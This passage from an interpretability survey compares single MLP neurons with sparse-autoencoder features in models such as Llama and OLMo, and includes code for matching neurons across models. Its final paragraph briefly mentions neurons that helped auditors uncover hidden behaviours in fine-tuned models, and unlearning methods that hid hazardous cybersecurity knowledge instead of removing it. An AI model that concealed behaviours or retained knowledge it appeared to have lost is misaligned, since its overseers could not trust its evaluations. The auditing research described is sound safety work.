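The paper concludes that fine-tuning replaces most of the circuit's neurons but leaves the circuit in the same layers. The neurons selected before and after fine-tuning still overlap far more than they would by chance. In the tuned Llama model, more than 80% of the selected neurons were in the last three layers, and two random selections concentrated there would share only about one neuron.

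Part of the turnover must come from the cut-off at 200, because a neuron that falls from 190th to 210th place counts as lost. Cavus and colleagues also saw turnover, though less of it, when they resampled the data for a single Gemma model. Their overlap scores were 0.45 to 0.69, while the four overlaps in the table are between 0.06 and 0.17 on the same measure. The methods and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but noise in the selection probably doesn't explain all of the turnover. The result is also compatible with the 75.4%, because a neuron can keep nearly the same weights and still matter less to an answer if the residual stream it reads has changed.

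Two further studies suggest that whether a finding holds in another model depends on the task and the type of unit. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) compared a mathematics model and an image-reading model, both derived from Qwen2.5-7B. Of all the units that either model used for reasoning, 74.5% were active in both. But most of the shared units were in the attention blocks, so the figure is weak evidence about MLP neurons. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) found that tuning considerably changed which neurons LLaMA-2-7B uses for particular kinds of instruction. The new ones appeared mainly in the early and late layers.

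To check a particular neuron directly, the researcher runs both models on the same text, split into the same tokens, and correlates the neuron's activations in one model with those in the other. A high correlation shows that the neuron still responds to the same text. To find out whether it still has the same effect on the output, the researcher has to repeat the intervention in the second model.

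### Matching neurons by their activations

If two models come from separate training runs, the researcher has to search for a neuron's counterpart. The standard method is to run both models on the same text, calculate the Pearson correlation between the neuron's activations and those of every neuron in the other model, and take the neuron with the highest correlation as the best match.

A best match always exists, and with tens of thousands of candidates it can look good by chance. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* therefore subtracts a baseline. It multiplies the activations of each layer in the other model by a random matrix, which mixes all the layer's neurons together. The mixed coordinates carry much the same information, but none of them is a neuron. The difference is the neuron's excess correlation:

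excess = average over the other models of (highest correlation with a neuron − highest correlation with a mixed coordinate)

If a neuron's correlations with its best matches in four other models average 0.82 and the baseline averages 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.57. The paper counts neurons above 0.5 as universal but says no threshold is correct in principle.

The sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary, so two equivalent neurons in different OLMo runs could have a correlation of −0.9. Researchers should therefore use the absolute value of the correlation, or match neurons on x_gate, whose sign is meaningful.

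Different tokenisers cause another problem, because correlation requires pairs of values from the same place in the text. One tokeniser may keep "volcanoes" as a single token while another splits it into "volcan" and "oes", so a neuron has one activation for the word in the first model and two in the second. Researchers usually combine the activations within stretches of text that both models share, such as words. This loses some detail, since a neuron that fires only on "oes" would appear to respond weakly to the whole word.

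Llama-3.1-8B has wider layers than OLMo 2 7B, so a one-to-one pairing would leave at least 3,328 Llama neurons in each layer without a partner. Choosing the best match separately for each neuron avoids this, but what one neuron detects in one model may be split across several neurons in the other. Suppose a neuron fires equally often on "Egypt" and "Denmark", and the other model has a separate neuron for each country. The first neuron's correlation with either one is only about 0.71. With a baseline of 0.25, the excess is 0.46, so the neuron doesn't count as universal even though the other model detects the same words.

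This code matches one layer of each model, averaging activations within words:

```python
import re
import torch

def by_word(text, offsets, acts):        # acts: one row per token
    acts = acts.float().cpu()
    spans = [m.span() for m in re.finditer(r"\S+", text)]
    owner = torch.full((len(text) + 1,), -1)
    for n, (start, end) in enumerate(spans):
        owner[start:end] = n
    word = torch.tensor([int(owner[end - 1]) for _, end in offsets])
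    keep = word >= 0                     # drops start tokens and spaces
    total = torch.zeros(len(spans), acts.shape[1])
    count = torch.zeros(len(spans), 1)
    total.index_add_(0, word[keep], acts[keep])
    count.index_add_(0, word[keep], torch.ones(int(keep.sum()), 1))
    return total / count.clamp(min=1)

def best_match(A, B):                    # rows are words from many texts
    A = (A - A.mean(0)) / A.std(0).clamp(min=1e-6)
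    B = (B - B.mean(0)) / B.std(0).clamp(min=1e-6)
    r = (A.T @ B / (len(A) - 1)).abs()
    size, match = r.max(1)
    mutual = r.argmax(0)[match] == torch.arange(len(match))
    return size, match, mutual
```

The tokeniser returns the offsets when called with `return_offsets_mapping=True`. Running `best_match` again with `B @ torch.randn(B.shape[1], B.shape[1])` in place of `B` gives the baseline.

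Comparing every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B with every neuron in OLMo 2 7B involves about 162 billion pairs. For 10 million words, computing the correlations takes roughly 3.2 × 10^18 operations, or a little over two hours at the GPU speed assumed earlier for recording. In the GPT-2 experiments, the best matches were mostly at similar depths, and *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found the same correspondence for whole layers in a wide range of models. Searching only the three layers closest in depth to each neuron would reduce the computation by about a factor of ten, though it would miss any match in other layers.

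### Five GPT-2 runs

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* applied the method over 100 million tokens to GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, five of each size. Although sharing an architecture, data and tokeniser should make matches easier to find, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in GPT-2 medium were universal. The share was also 1.3% in Pythia-160M, and it was 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The paper suggests that larger models may have a smaller share, but size can't fully explain the differences, because Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small have the same number of neurons.

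The universal neurons were unusually easy to interpret. They were inactive on most text and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron with a single meaning. Many responded to one word, and for 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responded to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. Others responded to the previous token, to a position in the text, or to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. A neuron with a good match in one of the other models usually had a good match in all of them.

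Many of these neurons also had near duplicates in the same model, including 105 that responded to the start of the text. A best match may therefore be one of several nearly equivalent neurons. If ablating it changes nothing, the duplicates may still be producing the same effect.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small runs through training, using 5 million tokens. The average share of universal neurons rose only slightly over the second and third quarters of training:

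| Excess correlation above | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Most universal neurons had therefore appeared by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training. The threshold affects the percentage of universal neurons far more than the amount of training does, so a percentage means little unless the threshold is given. Nandan and colleagues also compared two models at a time instead of averaging over four, which may be why their figures are higher than the 4.2% in the earlier study.

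More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. In the last two layers the figure was over 90%, while the middle layers changed more.

Zeroing the universal neurons in GPT-2 small changed its predictions substantially, while zeroing all the non-universal ones reportedly changed them very little. Taken literally, this means the model would make nearly the same predictions without about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is surprising enough to need replication. Much of the effect of zeroing universal neurons came from those in the first layer. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights, so zeroing them removes more from the residual stream. A fairer control would zero other neurons from the same layer that write equally large vectors.

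No one seems to have counted universal neurons across separate training runs of Llama or OLMo. For Llama, an outside researcher would have to train a second model. The two OLMo-7B runs that Zhu and colleagues trained would suit such a count, although they stopped after 18 billion tokens. A university group could also afford to train the smallest Olmicro model from several seeds, but the result might not apply to earlier OLMo generations.

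### Matches between families

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, searched for matching neurons across Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models with about 100 million to 30 billion weights. They ran each pair of models on about 10 million tokens and aligned the activations by their position in the text. They kept only pairs in which each neuron was the other's best match, and call these Rosetta neurons.

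The number of matches grew roughly as N^α, where N is the number of neurons and α is between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would therefore have three to five times as many matches, and the share of neurons with a match would be a third to a half as large. The method found few matches in untrained networks, and the number did not increase with network size.

Unlike the GPT-2 studies, this one doesn't require a minimum correlation, so its counts aren't comparable with theirs. It also takes the sign of the correlation into account. Qwen2.5 is the only one of the four families with gated neurons, and if the values recorded for it were full activations, the method may have missed matching neurons that happened to have opposite signs.

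Dravid and colleagues explain the slow growth with a model of how a network divides its neurons among features. A feature r gets an isolation score s_r, which is high when one neuron carries mostly that feature. The network chooses the scores to maximise

Σ w_r × log(1 + s_r), with Σ s_r ≤ κN

Here w_r is the feature's importance, and κN is a limit on total isolation that grows with the number of neurons. Because of the logarithm, a poorly isolated feature gains more from extra isolation than a well isolated one. If importance falls with rank as r^(−β), the best solution isolates features up to some rank r₀ and leaves the rest in superposition. The total isolation needed grows as r₀^β, so r₀ and the number of matches both grow as N^(1/β). With β = 2, four times as many neurons would give twice as many matches.

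The observed exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. This isn't strong evidence for the theory, since some value of β would fit any exponent between 0 and 1. A better test is the theory's prediction that matched neurons become more selective in larger models while unmatched neurons don't. In Pythia, the kurtosis of the matched neurons' vocabulary projections rose with model size, and the average for unmatched neurons stayed near zero.

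A neuron with a match in another model can be highly specific. Dravid and colleagues took a JavaScript neuron in Pythia-6.9B that had a match in OPT, and ranked program code in several languages by its activation. The top results recovered the true JavaScript set almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron that also activated on JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection. But this test compared only one neuron of each kind, and the study didn't cover Llama or OLMo.

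A match in another model family is a useful reason to examine a neuron before others. Most neurons have no such match, so failing to find one shows little.

### Types of neuron

Patterns in the weights are much more stable across models than individual neurons are. In all five GPT-2 medium runs, neurons that promote a coherent set of tokens became common after the middle of the network, and neurons that suppress such sets outnumbered them near the end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters had largely the same pattern. Runs can therefore have very similar kinds of neurons in each layer even when only about 1% of their individual neurons match.

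Gerstner and Schütze found a similar regularity in gated models, a shift from enrichment to depletion. In all 12 models they studied, the median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. The 12 were three Llama 3 models, Llama-2-7B, two first-generation OLMo models and six models from the Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families.

The first layer was an exception to this agreement and varied greatly from model to model. OLMo also had a separate cluster of conditional depletion neurons in its middle layers, where conditional enrichment neurons dominate in every model. A description of what middle-layer neurons usually do in Llama may therefore leave out a group that matters in OLMo. The comparison didn't include OLMo 2 or Olmo 3, which normalise the outputs of their blocks.

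Older models differ more. In GPT-2, neurons whose w_in and w_out point in nearly opposite directions are mostly in the first quarter of the network and are active on a large share of tokens. OPT's token detectors are also in the early layers, but Voita and colleagues identified them from activations, not weights, so they may not all meet the weight-based definition of depletion. Gerstner and Schütze think the contrast suggests that gated models have quite different internal structure. That's plausible, but GPT-2 and OPT also differ from Llama in training data and in how they handle position, and no experiment has changed only the gating.

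Entropy neurons, which adjust the model's confidence through the final normalisation step, are a more specific type with a more specific test. For every neuron in the last layer, Stolfo and colleagues compared the share of w_out's length in directions the unembedding matrix barely reads with the share of the neuron's effect that depends on normalisation:

share through normalisation = 1 − direct effect / total effect

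Both effects are changes in loss under mean ablation, with the normalisation held fixed for the direct effect. If the total effect is 0.04 and the direct effect is 0.01, the share is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.04 = 0.75.

In GPT-2 small and LLaMA2 7B, the neurons that wrote mostly in the weakly read directions also had the largest shares. Results were broadly consistent in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B, for a total of five model families. However, Stolfo and colleagues note as a limitation that effects vary across models, and Gerstner and Schütze found only two entropy neurons in OLMo-7B-0424. The mechanism recurs across models, but researchers have to measure its importance in each one.

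Entropy neurons also mostly keep the same index after fine-tuning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected ten from the last layer of each base model and each of its tuned versions, and the selections overlapped heavily. It concludes that these neurons can't explain why tuned models differ from base models in confidence. But the comparison covers only the neurons' weights, and the same neurons could still be more or less active after tuning. Recording their activations on identical text in both models would show whether they are.

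### Mapping the whole residual stream

Two models can hold the same information without having matching neurons. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues tested a method that relies on this in November 2026. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* covers 11 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion weights, which give 110 ordered pairs. For each pair, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and recorded the residual stream at the last token. They then fitted a matrix W that predicts the target model's vectors Y from the source model's vectors X, by minimising

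‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term keeps the weights in W small. W connects whole vectors, so the two streams can have different widths. Using only the last token avoids most of the tokeniser problem.

They used W to carry tools from one model to another. One was a direction that separates positive from negative film reviews, and another was a direction that scores possible answers to a question by how likely they are to be correct. For the second tool, they measured how much of the improvement from the target's own direction the carried one reproduced. If a model picks the right answer 34% of the time without a direction, 78% with its own and 74% with a carried one, the recovery is 40/44, or 91%. Averages over the pairs were:

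| Prompts used to fit the map | Sentiment accuracy | Recovery, common misconceptions | Recovery, science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 81.7% | 77% | 16% |
| Ordinary questions and unlabelled task prompts | 89.6% | 98% | 88% |
| Maths word problems only | 57.5% | 15% | −66% |
| No map, random direction | 52.2% | −6% | −150% |

When the map's training prompts included reviews, the carried sentiment directions did as well as the target models' own, which averaged 89.5%. The map trained on ordinary prompts failed on the science task, even though those prompts included 600 questions from the same science dataset. The questions came without candidate answers, and the correctness direction needs a question followed by an answer, so the map had little information about the relevant part of the stream. Armstrong and colleagues derived a coverage score that measures this problem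 without labels, and it tracked recovery across more than 16,000 runs.

This is stronger evidence of transfer than anything available for single neurons, but a mapped direction is generally a mixture of many coordinates in the target model's residual stream. A researcher could map a neuron's w_out from Llama into another model and search for neurons that write in the resulting direction, though the target may have no such neuron even if it represents the same concept. The study didn't try this, and it included no OLMo models.

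*SharedSAE* (2026) illustrates that models can share information without sharing axes. It paired individual residual stream coordinates across models by their best correlation, and the median correlation was only 0.14. Features from one dictionary learned for all the models corresponded far better. The weak match between coordinates is expected, since the architecture gives the residual stream no privileged basis.

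Similarity between whole streams may also depend on depth. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 models, including OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 800 reasoning problems. It used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far prompts with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other. Each model was divided at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. Across the 91 pairs of models, similarity averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

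The high CKA similarity in early layers is hard to interpret. In a separate comparison, untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 with each other, while trained models scored only 0.612, so much of the agreement in early layers may come from the architecture and the shared input. Low similarity in later layers doesn't rule out transfer, since Armstrong and colleagues transferred the correctness and sentiment directions between models at three quarters of each model's depth. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which vectors vary most, and a single useful direction can match well across models even when those directions don't.

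These results suggest that a neuron's counterpart in another model family could be harder to find near the output, where models also prepare predictions over different vocabularies, but this has not been shown for neurons. In the GPT-2 runs, which all shared a vocabulary, the universal neurons in the last two layers persisted most reliably through training.

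## Choosing between neurons and learned features

In 2023, many interpretability researchers began to move from single neurons to learned features, usually from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, which responded to DNA sequences, Hebrew text and nutrition statements, among other things. A rater who didn't know which units were neurons and which were features found the features much easier to interpret. According to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In late 2026, several groups argued that the field had abandoned neurons too soon.

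### The case against neurons

The theoretical argument is superposition. In four dimensions, at most four directions can all be perpendicular to each other, and the four axes are one such set. Four more directions fit in if some overlap is acceptable:

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

These directions are perpendicular to each other, and each has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every axis. The same construction in 4,096 dimensions gives 8,192 directions, and the cosines between the two sets shrink to ±1/64, or about ±0.016. If one concept lies along an axis and 100 concepts from the other set are also active, with random signs, they typically change the reading along that axis by about 0.16. The concept itself contributes 1, so the model can still detect it.

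Suppose the four axes of the small example are neurons and the eight directions represent eight concepts. The first neuron has a value of 1 for the concept on its axis and 0.5 for each of the four concepts on the diagonals. Its top examples would show one concept, and its moderate activations four unrelated ones.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for combinations of neurons that represent properties of text in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It trained probes to recognise over 100 properties and varied how many neurons each probe could use. If a probe with one neuron does as well as a probe with many, the model may have a neuron for that property. In early layers, many properties needed small combinations of neurons. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to higher-level properties of the context. Larger models used fewer neurons per property on average,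 though the trend differed between properties.

As with other probes, this doesn't show that the model uses these neurons. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that well-trained models use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. The stream needs the compression more. In Llama-3.1-8B, its 4,096 coordinates carry the output of 458,752 neurons and all the attention heads. Linsefors also expects that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefits.

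A neuron that looks polysemantic because it responds to unrelated texts may still have a single, easily understood effect on the model's output. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap note that Transluce's description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John". In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

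### The case against learned features

Someone has to train and check an SAE before researchers can use it. The one Neuronpedia hosts for Olmo 3 7B has about 65,000 features for a stream of 4,096 numbers. Each feature needs a reading vector and a writing vector, so the SAE has over 530 million weights. SAEs of this size for all 32 layers would have about 17 billion weights in total, more than twice as many as the model. At the GPU speed assumed earlier for recording, training one on 500 million tokens would take roughly three and a half hours, and training all 32 would take about 40 hours. That is manageable for a 7-billion-weight model, but developers usually train several versions to find good settings, and the computation needed grows with the size of the model.

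Features also miss part of what the model computes. In a widely discussed comment, Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage from replacing the residual stream at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction. The model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Papers tend to report this damage as a small rise in loss, which can hide its importance, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 therefore undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the point seemed true but that converting the damage to compute is difficult. Newer SAEs may do better than those of 2024.

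Training can also produce features that don't match the concepts a person would choose. A larger SAE often splits one feature into several, such as "punctuation" into commas, full stops and brackets, and it isn't clear which size gives the right set. A related problem, absorption, occurs because training rewards keeping few features active. Suppose an SAE has perpendicular features for "US state" and "Texas", and both have an activation of 1 on the word "Texas". A penalty on the sum of activations is then 2. If the "Texas" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same vector alone with an activation of 1.41, which lowers the penalty. The "US state" feature is then inactive on "Texas", so a researcher who uses it to find mentions of states will miss that one.

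Nor does good performance show that an SAE has found the model's own units. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that SAEs can function similarly without containing the same features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained SAEs with versions in which they fixed the feature directions or the activation patterns to random values:

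| Test | Trained SAEs | Partly random versions |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The trained features may still be meaningful, but these tests can't establish it.

SAEs have also done worse than simple baselines at a practical task, steering a model's writing. Wu and colleagues measured this with AxBench, a benchmark they introduced in 2025.

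### Replies and current SAE releases

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. When they used a supervised procedure to select and label the features, SAEs performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the weights. This suggests that the poor scores came partly from picking the wrong features. However, the supervised procedure requires labelled examples, and avoiding those is one of the main reasons to use an SAE.

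SAEs are also used commercially. In October 2025, Goodfire described a system it had deployed with the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal information. The system uses probes trained on SAE features.

Llama has several SAEs, including the Llama Scope collection for Llama-3.1-8B. Neuronpedia also hosts a Goodfire SAE for layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its labels can be as vague as those of neurons. For example, feature 39119 is labeled "clean and prepared processing". The examples on that feature's page come from 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 1.28 million tokens, so a rare feature may have few good examples.

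Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes an earlier SAE for Llama-3-8B. The company tried several datasets and found that a million chatbot conversations gave the most effective features for chat. The choice of text affects which features an SAE learns as well as how they are described, whereas with neurons it affects only the descriptions.

OLMo users have less choice. The Olmo 3 7B SAE that David Chanin released in May 2026 covers a single layer. It is a Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to reconstruct the activations from its first few features alone as well as from larger sets. This training tends to preserve general features alongside specific ones, which should reduce absorption.

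### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

In an October 2026 essay for Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons can be understood without a second network. He had helped produce some of that evidence in studies of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model.

The most famous polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. He also re-examined a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which information about cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They had assumed that later neurons recovered the car information from this mixture, but Cammarata reports in the essay that none do.

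His retraining experiments are a more direct test. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. After he retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions represented broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If a lack of room caused superposition, those neurons should have combined unrelated things.

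For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles" and estimates that:

- about 90% of poles have one main job, often with related offshoots
- about 7% have two related jobs
- 2% to 4% are not yet understood

He explains most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity by "recursive generalization". For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think these meanings were unrelated. Other cases come from the tools. A neuron for the *Titanic* also activated on apparently unrelated text, often because the next word was "boat", but the software missed this because it analyzed only the preceding words.

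Cammarata says that the 90% figure changes with what counts as one job and with how many weak activations are included. Almost any two topics have something in common, so a person or a language model looking for a connection will often find one. A useful control would mix the top examples of two unrelated neurons and ask the same judge whether the mixture has one main job. If the judge often finds one, the 90% is too high. Counting poles also makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If 10% of poles fail and failures are independent, 19% of neurons have at least one pole that fails, and some of the others have a different job at each pole.

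The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues tests neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B more systematically. They group a neuron's activations by the parts of the model that cause them and the parts that use them, and call each group a mode. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the paper accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, which passed three tests:

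- Given a description, a judge model distinguished text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Replacing a neuron's strong activations with simulated ones repaired 73% of the damage from ablating it, relative to the most that could be repaired.
- A model could write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

This is considerably better evidence than the essay's audit. But random text makes the first test easy, since a vague description such as "American geography" would separate passages about Colorado from most other text. The second test covers only strong activations, though Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. Bushnaq's warning about small rises in loss also applies to the 2.9% rise they measured after zeroing the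 weakest 92.2% of activations.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results rest on, because safety researchers mostly need explanations that hold in unusual situations. The post suggests testing on nonsense text, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and that Nanda finds the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, puts the share of a leading model's internals that anyone understands at below 0.01%.

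### How the architecture changes the choice

Cammarata's image models suggest that how readable neurons are depends partly on a network's design, and an older language-model experiment supports this. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete. It multiplies each value by its share under softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A concept therefore shrinks less if the model stores it in one neuron than if it spreads it across several. With SoLU, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%, with no loss of performance. However, SoLU may have made some of the remaining concepts even harder to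 find.

Llama and OLMo use gated neurons rather than SoLU. These neurons can have positive or negative activations, so one neuron may have two unrelated functions even without superposition. Analyzing positive and negative activations separately, or each combination of gate and up-projection signs if the gate is often negative, can distinguish the two functions without an SAE.

#### Mixture-of-experts models

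In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block contains many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Neurons in the other experts have no activation for that token. The model also multiplies each selected expert's output by a weight from the router, so a neuron's contribution to the residual stream is router weight × activation × w_out.

Routing can make neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives only program code, even an unselective neuron in it will have only code among its top examples. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested this in two models by sorting the same tokens into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet run this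 test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. Routing in that model depends much less on which token is being routed, so the result may differ.

The 92.2% figure also excludes the shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. It covers only the experts that the router chooses, where they kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons. Counting the shared expert's neurons, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. inneratom-ai needed only 12% for the same loss by ranking all active neurons together.

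For ordinary dense models, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model has to keep per token if its loss may rise by 2.9%:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need more neurons to preserve a prediction, though a smaller share of their total. The 7-billion-weight OLMo needs about 30% of its 352,256 neurons, or roughly 100,000, so a complete account of one prediction would be far too long to read even if every neuron had a perfect description. Circuits for one choice between two verbs can be much smaller, about 200 neurons in Llama, because they don't have to preserve the rest of the model's predictions.

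#### Models with sparse weights

Another approach is to train a model in which most weights are exactly zero. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 weights, too many to inspect individually. If all but a few were zero, a researcher could list all the neuron's inputs and outputs. The small model described earlier, which has a neuron for verbs such as "whispered", was trained this way. But the developer has to plan for this sparsity in training. Deleting most of the weights of an existing Llama or OLMo model would change its behaviour, so for these models the practical choice is still between neurons and learned features.

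### Which to use for which task

| | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | no training, but descriptions may need a large run | training for each layer, plus descriptions |
| Coverage | all MLP layers | any recorded vector, but only where an SAE exists |
| Error term | none if all neurons are included | always some |
| Readability | uneven, and each sign needs its own description | often better in ratings, though partly random SAEs score almost as well |
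| Other checkpoints | same numbering within a training run | retraining gives a new set of features |

An SAE is the more natural choice for surveying the contents of the residual stream, because the stream has no neurons and includes the attention blocks' output. Neurons are a better starting point for explaining what an MLP block adds, because their contributions sum to the block's exact output and neuron circuits can be about as small as SAE circuits. If a neuron has several meanings, researchers can still split its weights with ROTATE, whose channels predicted activations better than the nearest SAE features.

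Labelled text is more useful than neurons or learned features for detecting harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their top examples, descriptions and effects on the output. These neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled text. They are most useful when no labelled text exists.

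In the same experiments, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Researchers need to test the strength of the intervention with either kind of unit. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths, and two vectors that each worked for one task but together steered the model towards an unrelated one. A label that fits a neuron or feature at its normal strength may therefore be wrong when a researcher multiplies that strength by five or combines the unit with another.

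The clearest advantage of neurons over learned features is in comparing versions of a model. A researcher who trained a separate SAE on one layer at each of Olmicro's 1,707 checkpoints would have to match features across all of them. Using a single SAE avoids the matching, but its error may grow as the model changes. A neuron keeps the same number in every version, so the researcher can compare its weights and activations directly, although its role may change. Shone and Dunlap used this to study fine-tuned models, and found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods used to train them appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped to show how.
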